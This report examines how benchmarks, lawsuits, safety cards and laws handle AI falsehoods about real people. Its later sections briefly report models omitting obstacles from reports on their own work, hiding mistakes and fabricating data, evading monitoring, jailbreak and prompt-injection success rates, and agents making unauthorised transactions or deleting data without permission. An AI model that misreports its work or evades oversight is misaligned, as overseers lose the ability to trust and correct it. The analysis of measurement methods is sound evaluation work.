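FActScore gives every fact equal weight, as the paper acknowledges. PerplexityAI, for example, called the baseball player Eric Hacker a league's pitcher of the year when he had been its pitcher of the week. An invented conviction would have lowered the score by the same amount. Suppose one biography of 35 facts has three wrong dates and another has a single error, a false claim that the person went to prison. The first scores 91% and the second 97%, even though the second is more damaging. PersonQA's published scores don't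 distinguish between a wrong birthplace and a false accusation either. To fix this, testers would have to grade the severity of each error, as a later section discusses.

These tests also leave out most of the population. PersonQA uses publicly available facts, and everyone in FActScore has a Wikipedia page, including those in its "very rare" category. The steep fall in ChatGPT's accuracy was therefore entirely among people prominent enough for an encyclopedia. Accuracy might be even lower for people with no page, but FActScore's method can't measure it, because nearly every statement, true or false, would count as unsupported without a page to check it against.

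The score also excludes abstentions, although declining may be the best response to a request for a private person's biography. A model that declined 99 such requests and invented a criminal past in the hundredth would be scored only on the hundredth, and could get the same score as a model that invented something in all 100. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the number of facts per biography beside the score, which would distinguish these two models.

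FActScore uses one generated biography per person, which is enough to calculate the error rate for that response. But an invented fact near the beginning can lead to several more, so a high error rate may result from one chance mistake. Only repeated requests for the same biography would show whether the errors recur.

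## Legal cases over false AI statements about people

Lawsuits and complaints to regulators record severe false statements about identifiable people, which benchmarks of biographical facts leave out. The filings often include dates, who read the statements, and the alleged consequences. Like case reports in medicine, they describe individual cases in detail but can't show how common such errors are.

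How much a case establishes depends on how far it has progressed. When a defendant asks an American court to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support the claim. Summary judgment comes later, after both sides have gathered evidence. A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that a court can issue before a full trial.

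| Case | False or allegedly false statement | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host faced allegations of embezzlement | Summary judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen | A Norwegian man murdered two of his sons | Complaint to Norway's data protection authority, March 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A state was suing a solar company | Return to Minnesota state court, January 2026 |
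| Two Munich publishers v. Google | The publishers had links to scams | Preliminary injunction against Google, May 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Google's motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | Amended complaint, October 2026 |

Only Walters has ended in a ruling on evidence from both sides. The Munich court made provisional findings, and the other four cases still consist mostly of allegations.

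### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary anyway, which named the radio host Mark Walters as the foundation's treasurer and described the foundation as accusing him of embezzlement. Walters had no part in the lawsuit and nobody had accused him of embezzlement, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

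ChatGPT probably invented this, since it could not read the document it was summarising. Riehl, the only person known to have read the summary, already knew about the lawsuit and found within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

The court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen several warnings, would not have taken the output as fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that it acted with "actual malice", the stricter standard for public figures, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Third, Walters admitted that the output had done him no damage.

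None of these grounds makes the statement true, so a per-person audit would count it as one severe error with no known damage, although a tally of successful lawsuits would omit it. The case also provides no evidence about whether the error would recur after a correction, because Walters never asked OpenAI for one.

### Holmen and the European duty of accuracy

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation that filed a complaint for him in March 2025, ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The reply also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. Noyb searched newspaper archives for a real crime that ChatGPT might have attributed to the wrong man, but found nothing that explained the reply. ChatGPT therefore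 seems more likely to have invented the crime than to have confused Holmen with someone else, though the search could have missed something.

The true details make the error worse. They identify Holmen, so a reader can't assume that the murderer described is someone else with the same name, and they make the false parts more believable to anyone who knows his family. They would also raise the answer's score on a benchmark that gives every fact equal weight.

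A defamation claim requires someone other than the victim to have received the statement, but Holmen's complaint concerned a reply to his own question. Noyb relied instead on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Neither article requires proof that anyone else read the statement, believed it or acted on it, so they could cover errors like the one about Walters. The GDPR protects only individuals, so a company such as Wolf River could not use it.

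The duty is hard to apply to a language model because there is no single entry to correct. In an earlier complaint, from April 2024, noyb said ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about the person. That would also remove true statements, and a block on a common name could affect everyone who shares it.

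OpenAI said the reply about Holmen came from a version of ChatGPT without web search. Noyb accepted that the newer version no longer called him a murderer, but argued that the false information could still be inside the model. Testers could look for it by asking the same question with search turned off.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, found an Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint, says that no such lawsuit existed.

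The complaint also suggests where the error came from. Two of the pages Google cited, a press release and a news article from April 2022, described a real lawsuit by the attorney general against other solar companies and lenders, and neither mentioned Wolf River. Another cited page was a customer's review of Wolf River. The Overview seems to have conflated pages about the company with pages about somebody else's lawsuit. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that none of the cited sources mentioned Wolf River, but that doesn't fit the complaint's description of the review.

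The details of the accusation varied by search. One Overview dated the lawsuit to 2022, and another to March 2024. A third listed Wolf River among lenders that the state had sued and mentioned judgments returning more than $300,000 to consumers. Google's autocomplete also suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name.

Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to readers who apparently believed the statement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on a legal blog, quotes the company's allegation that a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claims were false. The company says it lost $24.7 million in 2024 and has estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. According to PPC Land, the cancelled contracts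 the company cited total $388,000, so most of the larger sums must depend on losses that are harder to trace. Four of the company's officers are also plaintiffs because some Overviews appeared to mention them by name, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*.

Some consequences could make the falsehood harder to detect. PPC Land reports that Reddit users repeated the claims. Several Overviews included advice to complain to the attorney general, and Wolf River says some customers did. A tester who later searched the web for evidence against Wolf River would find these posts and perhaps the complaints, and might treat them as independent support.

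Google said it had acted quickly to fix the problem. Yet on 11 November 2025, eight months after Wolf River sued, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still returned the claim about the attorney general, according to PPC Land. The correction may have covered some searches but not others. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline for moving it to federal court, so no court has yet decided whether the statements were defamatory.

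### The Munich ruling

On 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court issued a preliminary injunction against Google over a similar error. Google's AI Overviews had linked two publishers in the same media group to scams and subscription traps, and the injunction bars Google from repeating certain claims about them, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. According to Jacqueline So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, the court found that Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies, and that the accusations did not appear in the search results the system was summarising.

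German courts had treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for what other websites publish. The Munich court held that Google is directly responsible for an Overview because it contains new statements. It reasoned that Google could check an Overview against the pages behind it, and that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since no website had made the accusation. Google argued that users know AI output can be unreliable and can follow the links to check it. The court replied that users' ability to check does not excuse a summary that reads as complete and definite.

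The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter earlier in the year, but the company did not correct the claims, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Google called the errors specific and narrow and said it would appeal, so the ruling is provisional. It still goes further than the American decisions, which have not yet found Google liable. According to *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026), two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

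### Keene v. Google

James Keene's case gives the clearest account of errors returning after a victim reported them. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. He then helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in return for a pardon. His conviction was later removed from his record, and his memoir became the television series *Black Bird*.

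Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the court's summary of Keene's allegations. In May and June 2025, Overviews stated that he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. The Overviews cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain these statements. The error probably came from the life sentence of Hall, who features in the same story. If so, the system attributed Hall's sentence to Keene even though the two men have different names.

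Keene complained to Google three times, and he says the company apologised each time and blamed an AI error. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes the additional statements in his amended complaint of October 2026.

| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 24–30 May 2025 | Overviews state that Keene is serving life without parole, and later that the sentence is for three murders |
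| 27 and 31 May 2025 | Keene complains to Google |
| 27 June 2025 | An Overview places his life sentence in Butner, North Carolina |
| After 27 June 2025 | Keene complains again |
| 15 June 2026 | An Overview again places his life sentence in Butner |
| 8 July 2026 | An Overview calls him a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| 27 September 2026 | An Overview calls him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" |
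| 28 September 2026 | An Overview mentions a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

If the dates are right, the Butner claim is a recurrence in the strict sense, because it came back almost a year after Keene reported it. The last three statements are new errors about the same person and are less severe than an accusation of murder. Checking only whether Google's output about Keene still contained errors would show no improvement between 2025 and 2026, while checking only for the murder accusation might show a complete fix, since the article lists no repeat of it in 2026.

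The last statement also shows why a true-or-false label is inadequate. Keene did receive a ten-year sentence for a drug conspiracy, but he denies ever facing a weapons charge. Similarly, one of the 2025 Overviews stated only that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", which is close to true, though the conviction no longer stands. The court allowed the claims about the life sentence to proceed, but not the claim over this statement.

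Most of the 2025 statements about Keene appeared when someone searched for his net worth, and another appeared when someone asked whether he was still alive. Judge Thomas Durkin gave weight to how ordinary these searches were when he refused to follow the Walters decision in September 2026. He reasoned that someone typing such a search wants facts and has no reason to doubt the summary, whereas Riehl had deliberately used a chatbot and seen repeated signs that its answer was unreliable. Google argued that a disclaimer accompanies every Overview, but Keene's lawyer said that test searches had shown none. Durkin left that dispute for later.

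Keene says that relatives, friends and acquaintances saw the false statements. In his amended complaint, he seeks at least $2.5 million in one place and apparently $250 million in another, and Bot Mutiny found no explanation for the difference. Google had not responded to the amended complaint when the article appeared.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams lists 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI products made about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine accuse him of sexual misconduct, with varying details. Others describe a shooting, a criminal record and abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Four state that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says that all 22 are false and that the products invented sources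 for such claims. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

He had complained several times before. In December 2023, he posted publicly about false statements from Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and a Google employee contacted him. The employee wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from his lawyers in July and August 2025, at least two days before the first of the 22 statements, but Adams had not seen them. The court record does not yet show whether the letters identified the same falsehoods that appeared later. The riot claim, however, was repeated within the 22 statements, on 15, 20, 21 and 27 August.

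The number of readers is even less certain. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system that, by his own account, constantly made things up about him. Adams accepted only that later evidence might support the figure. A chatbot's statement about its own audience is weak evidence because it could be another hallucination. Google's usage records would be a much better source. Starbuck also describes two people who asked him about what they had read, including one who believed he had joined the riot. The harm he claims is mainly emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family.

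Google's main reply to the court was that Starbuck had deliberately misused its AI tools to make them hallucinate, and it added that he had not named anyone they misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Starbuck's lawyer called this false and accused Google of blaming the victim. The products in the case include the consumer chatbot Gemini and Gemma, a model that Google offers mainly to developers. An answer from a developer tool can show what a model can produce, but ordinary users may never see anything like it.

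In July 2026, Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss. She wrote that she was not endorsing the allegations and that, in Delaware, a claim only has to have a conceivable chance of success to survive such a motion. Starbuck will still have to prove who received the statements and that the people responsible at Google acted with actual malice.

### One claim in several products

Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, and both Meta's chatbot and Google's AI allegedly made the false claim that he took part in the Capitol riot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). However, the two cases involve different models and at least largely different hallucinations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025).

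Both models may have learned the claim from the same misleading text, or each may have inferred from Starbuck's conservative activism that he had been at the Capitol. News of the first lawsuit may also have contributed to the second error. Starbuck sued Meta about six months before he sued Google, so articles connecting his name with the riot were already online when the 22 statements appeared. A system that searches the web could have retrieved the accusation without the denial.

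A falsehood can also pass directly from one product to another. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and an Indian news outlet over an article stating that he was on trial for sexual misconduct. PPC Land reports that the outlet had produced the article with an AI chatbot and that Microsoft's MSN site displayed it with Fanning's photograph. Testers who checked only Microsoft's own chatbot for false statements about Fanning would have missed the article.

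To detect such cases, testers have to compare the meaning of statements rather than their wording. The Overviews about Wolf River gave different dates and charges but shared the claim that the attorney general had sued the company. Testers could record the central accusation separately from its details and then look for it across searches, dates and products. They would also need to decide how broadly to define an accusation. The accusation of sexual misconduct against Starbuck appears nine times if they treat every such allegation as the same one, but most of the nine may be different errors if they count each alleged victim or incident separately.

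They should also record whether any source supports the accusation. In *Murray v. Alphabet*, a Utah man alleges that Google's Overview generated accusations of sex crimes that appeared nowhere else, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again*. If so, comparing the Overview with the pages it cites should expose the error. It might not expose an error like the one about Fanning, because a summary of the false article would match its source.

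### Missing denominators and unrepresentative victims

An error rate cannot be calculated from case reports, however many there are. Starbuck's list contains 22 false statements, but it does not record how many questions it took to obtain them or how many answers about him were accurate. Keene's screenshots show that a claim was present in June 2025 and June 2026, but not how often the same search gave a correct summary in between. To find out, someone would have had to repeat the search on a regular schedule and keep every result.

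The number of victims is just as uncertain. PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation lawsuits in the United States in the two years to November 2025. Six lawsuits would imply 6,000 victims if one victim in 1,000 sues, or 600,000 if one in 100,000 does. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because people who never see a false statement about themselves can't report it. The people affected in TransUnion v. Ramirez were easier to count because the company's records showed who had a false alert and which businesses had received it.

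The plaintiffs are also unusual. Walters had a national radio audience, Keene a television series, Starbuck a large online following and Wolf River its own general counsel. Benchmarks suggest that language models make more errors about obscure people, who are the least likely to have lawyers or to learn that an error led an employer to reject them. American law partly offsets this disadvantage because private plaintiffs generally have to prove only negligence rather than actual malice, but they still have to discover the statement and pay for a case. Holmen avoided some of these obstacles because noyb brought his complaint to a regulator.

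Strong cases may also settle before they produce evidence. Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University, expects companies to settle when they are vulnerable, according to PPC Land. Starbuck's case against Meta ended in a settlement that made him an adviser to the company. If strong cases settle more often, published judgments will make AI companies look less responsible for harm than they are. Settlements also end the exchange of evidence that could reveal how many users saw a statement and what the company did after a complaint.

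Leading prompts create a different problem. UTS (2026), an Australian university, reports that the false claims in the Munich case appeared after users accepted an autocomplete suggestion to add "scam" to a publisher's name. Such a search may produce an accusation even when a search for the name alone would produce nothing damaging. But people do run these searches, particularly when the search engine suggests them, so excluding them would also understate the harm.

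The number of people a prompt misleads depends on how often people use it as well as how often it fails. Suppose 10,000 people search for a man's name and 1% of them see a false accusation, while 100 people search for his name with "scam" and 80% see one. The neutral search misleads up to 100 people and the leading search up to 80, although the leading search's failure rate is 80 times as high. Keene's case suggests that severe errors can follow neutral searches too. Starbuck's complaint does not establish how often neutral searches produce such errors about him, because the court does not yet know which prompts produced the 22 statements.

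## What AI developers' safety reports measure now

AI developers are better placed than courts to measure how common severe errors are, because they can ask their models any number of questions, and some can draw on records of real conversations. Their safety reports cover factual errors, but most published rates count claims, responses or questions regardless of whom they concern, and few separate minor errors, such as a wrong date, from severe ones, such as an invented crime.

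### Errors in typical conversations

In December 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A second model with web access looked for factual errors in the responses. OpenAI reported the share of claims that contained an error and the share of responses that contained at least one major error. The table shows the rates given by Aigazine, a news site.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
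|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2's error rate per response (5.8%) is about seven times its rate per claim (0.8%), even though the per-response rate leaves out minor errors. At these rates, 100 responses contain at least 5.8 wrong claims among about 725 or more, so the average response makes at least seven claims. If errors are independent, someone who reads 20 responses has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one major error.

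The two rates also show different amounts of progress. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the share of wrong claims fell by 27% and the share of responses with a major error fell by 21%. Aigazine calls the change one of the biggest accuracy improvements in the GPT-5 series, while OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors.

Counting only major errors is a rough way to account for severity, but the card doesn't define "major". An error could be major because it spoils the answer to the user's question or because it could hurt the person it describes. Under the first meaning, a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime might count as minor if it came up in passing in a long answer about local politics.

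GPT-5.2's error rate with web browsing was below 1% in all five topics in OpenAI's breakdown, and a false accusation could appear in any of them.

A sample of typical conversations usefully weights errors by how often users encounter them, but it is poorly suited to finding rare errors about obscure people. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime in one conversation in a million, a sample of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including even one case.

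### Errors that users have flagged

After moving away from PersonQA, OpenAI began testing models on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra both include this test. OpenAI removes identifying information from the conversations and measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one.

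Suppose a user flagged a wrong birth date in a biography. If the new model gives the right date but invents a job, its response counts as an error on the first measure but not on the second. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but reproduced flagged errors significantly less often, so some responses probably replaced an old error with a new one. James Keene alleges a similar pattern in Google's search summaries.

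GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on both measures. OpenAI reports that the gains were largest at settings where the model answers quickly, with little reasoning.

This test comes closer to measuring recurrence than the others in OpenAI's cards, but it includes only errors that a user noticed. A friend of Arve Hjalmar Holmen might have flagged the false claim that he had murdered his sons, but an employer who believed it would have had no reason to. Errors that mislead readers are therefore the least likely to enter the test, and the person described can't flag a conversation they never see.

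Removing identifying information protects users, but if it also removes the names of the people they asked about, the test can no longer show whether the model repeats a falsehood about a particular person. OpenAI doesn't explain how it treats these names. It warns that the test's error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the conversations are especially likely to produce hallucinations.

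According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI also said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on "high-stakes" prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in flagged conversations. Without the starting rates, a reader can't tell whether the first figure means a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. The topics mainly reflect risks to users, such as being badly hurt by wrong advice about a medicine. But a casual question about a neighbour could produce an invented conviction that harms the neighbour.

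The flagged-conversation test appears again in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, and in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the seven main points of the card's safety overview, on topics such as cybersecurity, resistance to jailbreaks and whether models can evade monitoring. None is about factual errors, and the closest is a finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their own work. Such omissions can mislead the user who assigned the work, but they are a different problem from false statements about other people.

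### A hallucination rate that changed in an afternoon

A single rate means little without details of the test, as OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra shows. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the blog post from 3 September with the version online the next day.

| Version of the blog post | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
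| Early copies, 3 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| Copy from 5:20 p.m., 3 September | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |

These hallucination rates probably come from the flagged-conversation test, since the Astra card contains no other hallucination test. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the first and last versions but about a fifth in between.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. That difference is small for a score near 50% but large for a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, pointed out that the card doesn't give the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't judge how much of the change could be chance. If there were 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would represent 21 errors, with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage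 points. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about 0.6 points.

According to Forlini, the blog post reported each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* instead reports safety measurements at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because those settings account for the vast majority of use. If more reasoning reduces errors, a best score will understate how many errors most users see. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that developers should explain what changed whenever they revise a result.

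### Correct, incorrect and unsure

Anthropic counts wrong answers separately from admissions of uncertainty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from ECLeKTic, a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly, the lowest share of any model in the comparison, and said it was unsure about 55.2%. That leaves 32.7% correct, so when the model answered, it was wrong about 27% of the time. A ranking by accuracy alone would not show how often the model said it was unsure, and the same is true for the models tested on SimpleQA.

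Anthropic also tests whether models reject questions based on false premises. Mythos Preview did so 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. If a user asks why a man went to prison when he never did, a model that accepts the premise may invent a crime and a sentence, making the user's mistake look like established fact. Mythos Preview's 20% failure rate covers false premises in general, so it doesn't measure how often the model makes this error about real people.

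Another test in the card, MASK, measures whether pressure can make a model assert something it otherwise treats as false. Because MASK tests honesty rather than accuracy, a model that had learned a false accusation and repeated it consistently would pass.

A required answer format can also make a model more likely to answer when it lacks the necessary information. OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and measured how often models tried to answer anyway. GPT-5.2 did so 54% of the time, and 88.8% of the time when the prompt imposed strict requirements, such as giving only an integer. GPT-5.1's rate was about 34% in both cases. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instructions. A prompt that demands a yes or no about someone's criminal record could have a similar effect, so a model that avoids making accusations in open conversation may still make them when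 a company uses it to fill in a form.

### The Apertus test of defamation

Apertus is a family of open language models from Swiss institutions, led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. Before releasing Apertus 1.5 in October 2026, the developers tested it by hand for nine kinds of misuse or harm, including help with weapons, harmful health advice and defamation of private people. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests separately from the standard safety benchmarks.

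The defamation test found an invented lawsuit and partly correct biographies, and the results varied by language and name. FActScore would count the lawsuit as just one unsupported fact. In the biographies, as in Holmen's case, true details could make the false ones easier to believe.

Results vary between languages, so testing only in English is not enough. Suppose a model answers correctly about a woman in nine languages but invents a lawsuit in the tenth. Its average error rate across the languages is 10%. But if the tenth is the language of her home town, nearly everyone who looks her up will see the false claim.

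The variation between names is direct evidence that the model treats some people worse than others. Manual testing covers only a limited number of names, so it is better at showing that such errors occur than at estimating how many people they affect. But a person reading the answers can recognise a damaging claim that an automatic checker might count the same as any other error.

Outsiders can investigate Apertus more thoroughly than a commercial chatbot. Xu and colleagues released the models themselves, so other testers can ask the same version the same questions. The training data can also be downloaded. A tester who finds an invented lawsuit could search the data for the person's name and check whether the lawsuit belonged to a namesake. In Holmen's case, noyb had only newspaper archives to search.

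The developers of the first Apertus models removed personally identifiable information from the training data. This protects privacy but doesn't stop a model from making things up about people it has no information on. Testers also need to check for excessive refusals, which Xu and colleagues cover together with hallucination in the main part of their report.

### Better measures for other risks

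OpenAI already uses more informative measures for risks other than factual errors. For jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards, OpenAI gives an automated attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. Like HealthBench's worst-of-16 score, this is stricter than an average, which makes sense because an attacker needs to succeed only once. A single false accusation can likewise do serious damage if the wrong person reads it.

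The Astra card also includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to try to take control of the model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, estimated that an attacker given 15 attempts would have an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are averages across different scenarios, so a few scenarios could account for most of the successful attacks.

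OpenAI also reports separate results for users under 18. It introduced these tests in August 2026, and its Astra card covers six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra scored higher than Sol in all six. This group faces particular risks, and reporting its results separately keeps adults' results from dominating an average. But the group consists of ChatGPT users, so the results don't measure false statements about teenagers.

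OpenAI breaks down harmful outcomes by type for models that carry out tasks on a computer. Without a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, Astra had a harmful outcome rate of 3.4% overall, 6.8% for unauthorised transactions and zero for destructive actions. A similar breakdown of factual errors could separate false accusations from wrong dates.

OpenAI also grades the severity of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the user or developer intended. In coding tasks, it uses a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without permission. Astra's card reports about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than Sol received. The scale is based on the user's likely objections, and a user may not mind a false accusation against a stranger, so the scale would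 need a different definition for statements about someone else.

Finally, OpenAI estimates how often some problems will occur in real use. It takes past conversations, replaces the last response with one from the new model, and has an automatic grader look for violations. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 out of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. When it checked the method on GPT-5.5, the estimated rates of disallowed content typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.2.

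The same method estimates how often responses contain fabricated facts, but OpenAI warns that its grader is less precise in this category. When a problem is rare, even a small rate of false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If ten responses in 100,000 contained a severe fabrication and the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would flag about 100 responses wrongly and at most ten correctly. People would have to check the flagged responses before anyone could trust the estimate.

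### What the law requires developers to report

Laws on advanced AI require developers to report some serious incidents, but the American ones focus on disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
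- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

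An ordinary false accusation would meet none of these conditions. Even the highest estimate of Wolf River Electric's losses, $210 million, is about a fifth of the financial threshold, and a mistaken search summary isn't one of the specified kinds of conduct. Repeating the error about many people wouldn't necessarily qualify either, because the law doesn't add up separate incidents. If a reader attacked someone because of a false accusation, the injury would be physical, but it wouldn't have resulted from stolen weights or a loss of control.

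New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar focus but a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Under either approach, a false statement that cost one person a job would fall far below the threshold.

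The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI could cover harm to a single person. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, including a person's death, serious harm to a person's physical or mental health, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. None of these three requires a minimum number of victims. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other two.

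A false statement could therefore qualify as a serious incident if, for example, it caused a serious mental illness. It might also qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data and the GDPR requires those data to be accurate. But it is unclear whether regulators would treat one inaccurate chatbot answer as a serious incident. The developer would also have to learn of the harm and find a reasonably likely link to its model, which is difficult when, for example, a job applicant doesn't know why an employer rejected them.

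Developers can publish more than the law requires. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data, and set out how it would report such incidents in future. Such disclosures can describe an error without first establishing that it injured 50 people or cost $1 billion.

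## How a safety report could measure severe errors about real people

Most of the methods needed to measure severe errors about real people already exist, but testers use them for other problems, such as bad medical advice and mistranslation. A safety report could combine them in a six-step plan. The middle column of the table lists published practice. The right-hand column and the combination of all six steps are untested proposals.

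| Step | What testers have already done | What the plan adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose people | FActScore sampled people by fame, and the FTC study recruited ordinary consumers | A separate group of people who share a name with a criminal |
| 2. Write prompts | Medical benchmarks vary the details of each case | Separate results for ordinary and leading questions |
| 3. Repeat the prompts | Several benchmarks ask each question many times | A severe-error rate for each person |
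| 4. Check the answers | The FTC study helped participants check their own credit reports | A check by hand of every apparent accusation |
| 5. Grade severity | Doctors grade medical errors, and translators grade translation errors | A scale for statements about people |
| 6. Retest | OpenAI tests whether new models repeat errors that users flagged | Repeated tests of the same people, including harmless questions |

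### People and prompts

A sampling frame is the list from which testers draw people at random. The plan uses three:

- *Public people* have encyclopedia pages or similar records.
- *Private people* come from the general population and agree to take part.
- *Namesakes* have no criminal record but share a full name with someone whose crime was in the news.

Testers need a separate list of namesakes because a random sample might include very few of them, and their risk may be much higher, as it was in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. Testers can recruit many namesakes and then give them less weight when estimating a rate for the whole population.

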